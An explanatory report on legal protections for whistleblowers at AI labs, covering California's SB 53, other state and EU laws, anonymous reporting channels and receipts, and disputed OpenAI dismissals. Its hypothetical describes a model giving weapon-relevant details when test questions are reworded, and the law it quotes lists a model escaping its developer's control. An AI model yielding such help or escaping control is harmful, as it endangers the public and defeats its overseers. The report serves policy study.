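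The law leaves much of the design to the company. It doesn't define "reasonable" or require an outside operator, so the lab's own lawyers could run the channel. It also doesn't require the channel to verify employment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and thinks companies probably could.

OpenAI revised its policy less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, but AIWI found that the policy doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both anyway, but its staff can't tell from the policy. The penalties for neglecting these duties also look small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for offenses such as misleading the public or breaking the company's own framework, but not for failing to provide an anonymous channel. Breaching California's whistleblower protections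 carries a fine of up to $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Who can report, and about what

SB 53 gives covered employees the right to report anonymously. It defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer almost certainly qualifies, because she tests a model for dangerous abilities. It is much less clear who else does. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only part of the safety team. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide.

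California's AI safety law doesn't protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said she had wanted fairly broad protections, but the final law covered only certain people and certain threats. Luskin (2025) also criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with providing a secure internal channel and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

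Limiting the channel to covered employees can make them easier to identify. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, and only the 300 who count as covered can open the reporting page. The lab then knows that even a vague complaint came from one of those 300. It can avoid this by letting everybody use the page. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who can use its line, and AIWI urges other companies to copy it.

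A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
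- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's concern fits the first of these, but she may not be able to tell whether it is serious enough. She would have to judge whether the few useful answers she got from the model amount to expert-level help, and whether anyone could use them to kill more than 50 people. The law also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so her report would not qualify if the model only repeated a textbook.

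Many other serious dangers fall outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a criminal directs a model to carry out is also excluded, however much damage it does, because a human is in charge.

### An honest belief may not be enough

A covered employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that she is reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. To be protected from retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it, which also requires facts that would lead a sensible person in her position to the same belief.

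Suppose the engineer reworded five questions and the model answered all five with details the test was meant to show it would withhold. She probably meets both standards. A colleague on her team only hears about the answers at lunch and sincerely concludes that the model could help kill thousands of people. He can use the channel, but secondhand information may not give him reasonable cause, so anonymity may be his only real protection. If the lab identifies him as the author of the report and dismisses him, he may have no claim under SB 53.

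OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which is more than the law requires. But it defines good faith as a reasonable belief, which restores much of the law's stricter standard. AIWI also doubts that the promise gives employees any rights they could enforce in court beyond those they already have by law.

An employee's protection may also depend on who reads the report. When a report concerns a catastrophic danger, SB 53 protects an employee who tells someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. A compliance officer might be neither. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the law clearly forbids retaliation against people entitled to use the channel, and a court would probably be reluctant to leave them unprotected for using a channel the law requires. But the wording leaves a lab some room to argue that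 a report to a compliance officer isn't protected.

### Any employee can report a broken law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects every employee, covered or not, who has reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. SB 53 made this protection more useful for AI risks by creating new legal duties. A recruiter or an accountant at a large developer can now report that it has:

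- failed to follow its own published safety framework;
- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- released a new model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments;
- failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The engineer might be able to use this route too. If her lab's framework promises to test models with varied wording, and the testers used only one version of each question, the lab has arguably broken the law already, and she would not have to show that anyone might die. If the framework promises nothing so specific, she may have to wait until the lab announces that the model passed. That announcement could be misleading, but it might not come until the day of the release. SB 53 also excuses statements that a company made reasonably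 and in good faith, though the lab would find that harder to claim if she had already told her manager about the reworded questions.

A recruiter who discovers a violation can report it under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. SB 53 does not reduce these rights, but it guarantees the anonymous channel only to covered employees. If she isn't covered, she may have to give her name or report outside the company.

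### Reporting to the state

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general without telling her lab first, and she can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. She can also report to a "federal authority", though SB 53 doesn't define the term and it may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't require either recipient to accept anonymous reports or keep her name confidential.

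SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a lab can't obtain them with a records request. The attorney general can still pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general must first consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the employee's anonymity. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish yearly figures on these reports without compromising the employees' confidentiality.

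A state lawyer may not be able to judge whether five answers from a model would help someone make a weapon. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. Even with expert help, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the lab hasn't broken the law. It would therefore help if the engineer's report included any breach of the lab's framework.

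### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, the Act's obligations are much the same as SB 53's, but it requires a more detailed safety framework and faster incident reports. METR doesn't say whether the Act requires an anonymous internal channel, so staff in New York may not get one.

New York's general whistleblower law may help them more. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when the employer has broken no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a threat of significant harm to a single person can be enough, so if the engineer worked in New York, she wouldn't need to estimate whether more than 50 people might die.

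Illinois has passed a similar AI law, SB 315, most of which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Covered employees will be able to report to the state's attorney general, mainly through a workplace rights hotline, or to its emergency management agency. The law also forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of it in good faith. Because this clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, METR thinks it might protect someone who goes to the press or the public.

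### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel. Each member country decides whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. If an employer later identifies someone who reported anonymously, the directive protects that person like any other whistleblower, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower, among others.

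The directive covers breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. This protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a careless bioweapons test could be a breach. An engineer in Paris could report the test as a breach without showing that it met California's threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

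She could report anonymously through an online tool that the AI Office launched in November 2025. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to enforce the rules for powerful models. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool too, but METR says the EU protections apply to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients it covers, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5 covers reports to them. Google DeepMind's staff in London would generally have neither Californian nor EU protection and would have to rely on British law.

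OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to a healthy risk culture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the code's examples of such a culture include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website. Google and xAI still hadn't published their policies in January 2026, but they could argue that they don't have to, because publication is only an example in the code.

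### Is a post on Blind a protected disclosure?

In California, a post on Blind is almost certainly not a protected disclosure, even if everything in it is true. Legal protection depends on what a report discloses, what its author believes and who receives it. A Blind post could meet the first two conditions but would usually fail the third.

If the engineer posts only that her lab "rushes its safety tests", that is probably too vague to disclose either a catastrophic danger or a violation of law. Her post might well disclose one or the other if she explains that the testers asked each question only once, that the framework requires more, and that the model gave dangerous answers to reworded questions. The answers she saw would also help show reasonable cause.

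But section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports only to certain people and authorities, which don't include Blind or its readers. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's rules don't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. She might be slightly better protected if she posted in her lab's private channel on Blind, where a manager could see the post, because she could argue that she had told someone with authority over her. That argument is weak, because she addressed everyone in the channel and may not be able to show that any manager read her post.

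| Law | What the post must disclose | What its author must believe | Could Blind be a valid place to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for covered employees in California | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Almost certainly not |
| Section 1102.5, for all employees in California | A violation of law | Reasonable cause | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | A violation of that law | Good faith | Possibly, since the clause names no recipient |
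| EU directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Reasonable grounds | Only if the post is public and meets further conditions |

Reporting to the attorney general as well wouldn't protect the engineer's post. The report would be protected, but the lab could say it was punishing her only for the post. Misconduct under OpenAI's policy includes unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties and unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels". OpenAI might apply either rule to a detailed post on Blind.

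Federal labor law protects most private-sector employees in the US when they discuss pay and working conditions with one another, including online. This covers much of what people write on Blind. An engineer who warns that a model could help a stranger make a weapon could not count on this protection, because the warning isn't mainly about working conditions.

The EU whistleblower directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. An engineer in Paris might qualify if she had already reported to an authority that failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed there was an imminent danger to the public interest. Her post would probably have to be readable by anyone, because the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain. A post in her lab's private channel might not count, though it would reveal much less to outsiders.

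## Does anonymity protect a reporter from retaliation, or make retaliation harder to prove?

Anonymity does both. An employer can't retaliate against a reporter unless it knows or guesses who she is. But if it guesses correctly and dismisses her, she usually has to show in court that it knew or suspected she wrote the report. The employer can give another reason for the dismissal and deny knowing who wrote the report, and an anonymous channel makes that denial easier to believe.

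Some invented numbers illustrate when anonymity helps a reporter even though it makes retaliation harder to prove. Suppose a lab dismisses 40% of the people it believes have reported it. Half of the dismissed employees who signed their reports win compensation, but only a fifth of the anonymous ones do, because they struggle to prove what the lab knew. If the engineer who doubts her lab's bioweapons test signs her report, she has a 20% chance of losing her job without compensation. If she reports anonymously and the lab has a 50% chance of identifying her, that risk falls to 16%. Anonymity leaves her worse off only if the chance of being identified is above 62.5%. That chance would probably be far lower if hundreds of people could have written the report, but it might well be higher if she was one of eight people at a meeting and the only one who objected.

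The calculation assumes that a lab is equally willing to dismiss anonymous and named reporters. A signed report may deter the lab from dismissing its author, because a dismissal a few weeks later would look like retaliation to a jury.

### What an employee has to prove in California

The leading California case, *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), began partly with an anonymous hotline. Wallen Lawson looked after products for PPG, a paint manufacturer, in Lowe's home improvement stores. By his account, his supervisor, Clarence Moore, began ordering him in spring 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers hadn't ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back.

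Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore directly that he wouldn't take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of evaluating Lawson. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson on the recommendation of Moore and Moore's supervisor. PPG said Lawson had failed to meet the goals of a performance improvement plan, and he had in fact often missed his sales targets.

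A federal trial judge rejected Lawson's claim because he couldn't show that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ruled that the judge had used the wrong test. A claim under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code has to follow the steps in section 1102.6:

1. **Protected disclosure.** The employee shows that she reported to one of the recipients that section 1102.5 lists, such as a government agency or her manager, and had reasonable cause to believe that she was disclosing a violation of law.
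2. **Adverse action.** She shows that the employer dismissed her or treated her badly in some other way that the law recognizes.
3. **Causal link.** She shows that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in that action. The employer may have had other, legitimate reasons too.
4. **Shift of the burden.** The employer now has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

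Some details of California's whistleblower law suit safety staff. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), a model jury instruction, an employee's motive for reporting is irrelevant, and the law protects a disclosure even if making it was part of her job. She also doesn't have to name the law she thinks her employer broke. But the statute doesn't protect someone who merely thinks a policy is unwise.

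Under this test Lawson could win even if his sales were as bad as PPG said. But Kruger confirmed that an employee still has to prove retaliatory intent, and an employer can hardly intend to punish someone for a report without at least suspecting that they made it. The court was only asked which test to apply, so it didn't have to decide whether PPG knew who had called the hotline. Lawson's refusal presumably gave Moore a good idea of who had called. It also gave Lawson a second basis for his claim, since section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law.

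The engineer is in a similar position because she had already objected to her manager in person. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the test broke the lab's published safety framework, and therefore state law, that objection may be a protected disclosure. She could sue over it without proving who wrote the anonymous report, and the lab could hardly claim that it didn't know she had objected. An email to her manager after the meeting, repeating the objection, would give her a record of it.

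### When the employer only believes she reported

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code also prohibits an employer from retaliating "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information" to one of the listed recipients, even if that belief is a guess or a mistake. An anonymous reporter therefore doesn't have to prove that she wrote the report if she can prove that the lab thought she did. The lab might answer that it only suspected her, but that would be a weak argument if it had dismissed her because of the suspicion.

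The same words protect a colleague whom the lab blames by mistake. He would still need reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation, which could be hard to show if he attended the meeting and thought the test was fine.

SB 53 has no equivalent wording. Its retaliation section, as published by FindLaw, forbids a developer from retaliating against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. If the lab correctly identifies the engineer, those words cover her. A colleague mistaken for her has disclosed nothing, so the lab could argue that the section doesn't protect him.

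A court might well reject that argument. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the US Supreme Court allowed a police officer to sue after his department demoted him in the mistaken belief that he was supporting a candidate for mayor. But his claim rested on the First Amendment, and a court might read a statute more narrowly.

| Situation | Section 1102.5 (violations of law, all employees) | SB 53's own section (catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, covered employees) |
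|---|---|---|
| The lab correctly guesses who reported | Protected | Protected |
| The lab blames the wrong colleague | Protected, if he had reasonable cause | Unclear |
| The lab acts because it expects a report | Protected, on the same condition | Unclear |
| The lab punishes a relative who also works there | Protected | No such clause |
| The burden shifts to the employer | Yes | Yes |

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code also protects family members of anyone who has reported or whom the employer believes has reported (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). SB 53 doesn't cover relatives, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could strongly discourage reports, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

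SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, so the difference matters most when a report concerns a danger that breaks no law.

### Dismissed six weeks later

Suppose the lab promises in its framework to test models with varied wording, and the engineer reports through the lab's anonymous channel that the testers didn't. Three days later, the compliance team asks for a list of everyone who opened the test results. The next week, her manager stops inviting her to planning meetings. Six weeks after the report, the lab dismisses her, citing the confidential files she copied to a personal folder in January, against the rules.

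She should have little difficulty with the first two steps, because she reported what looks like a violation of law to people with the power to investigate it, and the lab dismissed her. At the third step, the lab says that the people who decided to dismiss her did not know who had written the report.

The timing of the engineer's dismissal, on day 42, may help her. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), creates a "rebuttable presumption" in an employee's favor if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of certain protected activity. According to the law firm LCW, this rule took effect in January 2024, and section 98.6 covers some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. An employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91. The lab can also rebut it, and one obvious way to try would be to present evidence that nobody knew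 who the author was.

It is unclear whether the presumption in Section 98.6 applies to a report that only SB 53 protects. Section 98.6 refers to Chapter 5 of one part of the Labor Code, but Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) lists SB 53's whistleblower provisions under a new Chapter 5.1.

The engineer would be much safer with evidence that the lab suspected her. Once she sues, her lawyers can demand internal records and question her manager under oath. They would look for:

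- requests for access logs, calendar entries or old emails that somebody could have used to identify the author;
- messages in which a manager named her or hinted at her;
- changes in how the lab treated her soon after the report arrived;
- the penalties that other people received for copying files.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a lab from trying to identify a reporter, but a search leaves records that would make it harder for the lab to claim it had no interest in the reporter's identity.

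Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that her manager suspected her and, if he did, a 75% chance that the suspicion contributed to her dismissal. The chance that it contributed is then 45%, and she loses because she needs more than 50%. If she had signed the report, the manager would certainly have known it was hers, and she would have passed the third step easily, at 75%. A message showing that the manager had asked who opened the test results might raise the chance that he suspected her to 90%. The chance that suspicion contributed to her dismissal would then be about 68%, enough to shift the burden to the lab.

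The lab now has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might succeed if it had dismissed three other people for copying files, but would probably fail if it had only warned them. If it searched her laptop only to find out who had written the report, she can argue that without the report it would never have discovered the copying. The test in Section 1102.6 is what would have happened if she hadn't reported, so her argument fits the wording, though a court might still think the breach serious enough to justify dismissal.

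An employee who suspects retaliation can't wait indefinitely for evidence to turn up. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, she has one year from the retaliation to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, unless a particular law provides otherwise.

SB 53 offers quicker help to covered employees. A judge can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the lab has retaliated, which an employee may be able to show before she has seen its internal messages. The judge must consider whether the lab's action would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can also ask the court to make the lab pay her legal fees.

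### A receipt she can open later

An anonymous reporter may have nothing that connects her with her report. NASA gives pilots such a record by returning a dated strip with their name on it, but it has to see the name first. A sealed receipt would give the engineer a similar record without showing anyone her name:

1. Her own device picks a long random number. It then hashes the text of the report, her name and the random number together.
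2. She sends the hash along with the report. The channel signs and dates the hash and returns a copy through her mailbox.
3. She keeps the text, the random number and the signed copy somewhere the lab can't reach.
4. If she ever needs to prove that she wrote the report, she reveals the text, her name and the number. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches.

Without the random number, the lab could identify her from the receipt by hashing the report with each employee's name until one matched, as with hashed email addresses. A 128-bit random number has more than 10^38 possible values, far too many to try.

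The reporter has to send the hash with the report. Otherwise, anyone who read the report later could hash it with their own name and claim to have sent it. Even then, the receipt proves only that whoever sent the report put her name in the hash. One friend could send the report and let another claim it, though they would have little reason to.

If the lab runs the channel, she should also deposit the hash with a lawyer or an independent timestamping service. Otherwise the lab could say it never received the hash, or received it only after dismissing her.

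Ring signatures, which prove that one member of a list signed a message, can also do this. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman suggested that a cabinet member who had brought down a prime minister might later want to take credit. In the toy signature described earlier, the engineer picked the numbers 4 and 2 at random for her two colleagues. If she had instead calculated them from a secret phrase, she could later reveal the phrase to show where both numbers came from, leaving hers as the only one that required a secret key. Sunoo Park and Adam Sealfon developed this idea in 2019 as claimable ring signatures, which let the real signer prove authorship while preventing anyone else from claiming it. With one of these, the engineer could prove at the start that an employee wrote the report, and later that she was that employee.

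Either method creates a secret that could expose her. If the lab found the random number or the phrase on her work laptop, it could identify her with certainty instead of guessing. Opening the receipt also gives the lab proof that she disclosed the information. That shouldn't hurt her if the law protects the report, but if she had posted the information on Blind, she would be giving the lab evidence for a breach of contract claim against her.

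A sealed receipt proves that a reporter wrote the report and when, but not what her employer knew. If nobody else could open it before her dismissal, it is no evidence that the lab had identified her. Under section 1102.5 she may not need to prove authorship, because the lab's belief that she reported is enough. The receipt is more useful under SB 53, which protects her "for disclosing", and for showing that she reported in the 90 days before her dismissal.

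She could create evidence of the lab's knowledge by opening the receipt earlier. If her manager seems to have guessed that she made the report, she can write to the compliance team, prove that the report was hers and ask the lab not to retaliate. If the lab dismissed her the following week, it couldn't then deny knowing that she was the reporter. But she would lose her anonymity, unnecessarily if she had misread her manager's behavior.

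### OpenAI's disputed dismissals

Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it is to establish why someone was dismissed, even when everyone knows who said what. Around 1 October, the company dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

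OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't publish the details. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to Koch and two co-authors, who are critical of the company, Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked,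 and that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why the company considered it a reason for dismissal.

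The earlier dispute concerns Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, who had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company.

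Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. That may be too pessimistic for California. If one of her objections was a protected disclosure, she would only have to show that it contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But objecting to a lawful product isn't reporting a violation, so her objections might not count as protected disclosures. The researchers could have the same problem, because section 1102.5 protects reports to government agencies and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither.

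Neither dispute was about the use of an anonymous channel, so they don't show whether one would have protected these employees. It could hardly have helped Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR under his own name, or a vice president of product policy, who has to argue about products openly. The disputes also don't show that OpenAI has ever tried to identify someone who used its Integrity Line. In both cases the company knew who the employee was, and the two sides disagreed only about the reason for the dismissal. An anonymous reporter might first have to prove that the company had guessed who she was, and then face the same disagreement.

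If the report about the phones is right, a reporter's personal phone may also be a poor place to keep her evidence. A lab might ask to see the phone while investigating something else, and find the random number that opens her receipt.

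## What would whistleblower law need to add?

Congress is considering a bill that would protect AI lab employees who report serious dangers, even when no law is broken, but it does not address anonymity. To make a verified but anonymous channel safe to use, lawmakers would also have to stop employers from trying to identify employees who report, limit what a court can get from the channel operator, and protect staff who report through an independent channel. Versions of most of these rules exist in US securities law, in Australia or in Europe.

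### The bills before Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass workers for reporting any of three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
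- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would let workers report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back and twice her lost pay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said in the Lawfare podcast *A Right to Warn* that he saw no real downside to the bill and that at most it "doesn't go far enough".

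In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. The same month, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with a section against retaliation. In July they introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill that came out of that draft. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), covers audits and incident reports but doesn't mention whistleblowers.

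| Bill | Latest known status in December 2026 | What it would do for reporters | What it would do for anonymous channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In Senate committee in June 2026 | Covers paid contractors and dangers that break no law; sets one belief standard; bars waivers. It has no clause on suspected reporters, no presumption of retaliation and no fines | Nothing |
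| Defense bill amendment | Proposed in June 2026; Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December | Nearly the same | Nothing known |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Bans retaliation | Nothing known |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee in September 2026 | Nothing in the sponsors' announcement | A confidential way to report critical safety incidents to the government |
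| Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act | Passed the Senate in April 2026; on the House floor list for 30 November | Strengthens protection for staff of federal contractors | Nothing known |

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. States are also acting. For example, the Utah Legislature's *AI Transparency Act*, a 2026 bill, proposed whistleblower protections related to advanced AI models.

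The contractors bill could matter to labs that have government contracts. It would forbid officials to ask a contractor to retaliate, according to ModernAction's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*. An existing federal statute protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety related to a contract, so the engineer who doubts her lab's bioweapons test might already have some federal protection if the government is buying the model.

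The FRONTIER Act could also help the engineer by giving the federal government power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated a suspension order could pay up to $10 million a day. At present, even a regulator who believed her might be unable to stop the release.

But the same bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Such obligations make up much of California's SB 53. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, would presumably survive because it applies to all employers. It also covers breaches of federal law, so the engineer could report that her lab had broken the FRONTIER Act. It is less clear whether the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires would survive. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence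 that preserves state whistleblower laws.

### A ban on looking for the author

The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a lab from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find out who had written anonymous letters about a senior recruit. They failed, but British regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. Those regulators supervise banks, and nobody has similar powers over American AI labs.

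The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids people who handle a report from revealing the whistleblower's identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, without consent, with limited exceptions for official investigations and court cases. Australia's Corporations Act has a similar rule, and breaking it can be a crime. But both rules mainly restrict disclosure, and neither clearly covers a manager who works out the name himself by comparing a report with a calendar invitation. An American law should therefore also ban attempts to identify a whistleblower.

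*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide published with AIWI, recommends anonymous and confidential channels at companies and government agencies. It doesn't propose a ban on identifying whistleblowers.

Labs would object that they can't investigate a report without asking questions that might reveal its author. To check the engineer's complaint, somebody has to find out who ran the test and how. Australian law lets a company pass on details that are reasonably necessary for an investigation, provided it takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk of identifying the reporter. For example, a lab could have someone outside the engineer's division examine the results without requesting a list of everyone who had opened them.

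A lab also has to be able to investigate suspected theft. The law could allow a search for this purpose if an independent director approved it in writing and limited it to the suspected theft. If the engineer later sued, the written approval would be evidence of what the lab had been looking for and when.

### Limits on records and subpoenas

The law could let operators keep the text of each report, the replies and the dates, but forbid them to keep network addresses, device identifiers or the work email address used to verify employment. Operators would then have less information for a court to demand. Neither the U.S. Senate bill nor AIWI's guide includes such a limit on what operators may keep.

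Operators have good reasons to keep some logs, such as stopping an attacker who floods the channel with messages. They can usually stop such an attack by counting connections in memory for a few minutes and then discarding the count. The law would also have to state that an operator who follows the logging limit isn't destroying evidence. Otherwise the operator might start logging as soon as it expected a lawsuit.

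An outside auditor could check whether the operator was complying. An audit shows only how the systems work when the auditor looks, so some visits should be unannounced. Audits should also cover backups, vendors and test systems, since Blind's 2018 exposure came from a test environment. Even then, an operator determined to keep a secret log might avoid detection.

Some records will survive, and companies will try to subpoena them. Under Australia's Corporations Act, a court generally can't make anyone reveal a whistleblower's identity unless it considers this necessary in the interests of justice. An American law could be more specific and require a judge to find that:

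- the operator had notified the reporter through her mailbox and given her time to object without revealing her name;
- the company had strong evidence for every part of its claim that it could prove without the name;
- the company had no other reasonable way to get the information;
- its need for the name outweighed the harm to her and to future reporters.

This test would be much harder to meet than California's current one, under which slight evidence can be enough. It would also make it harder for a manager falsely accused of a crime to learn the accuser's name. He could still get the name if he had strong evidence that the accusation was false, and the judge could let his lawyers see it but not the lab.

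California couldn't solve the problem alone. Federal courts generally apply their own privilege rules to federal claims, so a lab could avoid a state shield law by suing under the federal trade-secret statute. Congress could bind both state and federal courts, but would probably make an exception for criminal investigations. The law that protects the identities of people who report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission expressly leaves the attorney general free to present whistleblowers' evidence to a grand jury. An AI law with the same exception would leave the engineer's identity unprotected if she reported a crime.

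### Who should be able to receive a report?

The Senate bill protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. If the engineer sent her report to a nonprofit with a well-designed verified channel, she might have no protection until the nonprofit passed it to one of those recipients, and perhaps not even then.

British law offers a partial model. It lists organizations to which workers can report particular kinds of wrongdoing with legal protection. Most are public bodies, but the list includes a children's charity, the NSPCC, for child welfare. A regulator could approve independent AI safety channels in the same way. The law could then treat a report to an approved channel as a report to the government, so the employee would be protected as soon as the channel received it.

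Labs would worry about secrets going to a private organization, so the regulator could limit approval to sealed channels that meet strict security standards. Blind wouldn't qualify, because everyone in a company channel can read its posts. LawAI suggests a government office or hotline instead, perhaps at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and says that if trade secrets were a serious concern, the law could protect only reports made there. That might reassure labs, but the law should still protect employees who tell their managers first, since managers can often correct a problem fastest.

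The SEC already accepts anonymous reports, but a whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for a reward must use a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity document, keeps a signed copy of the report form and certifies to the SEC that this has been done. The client has to give the SEC a name only if the case leads to a reward.

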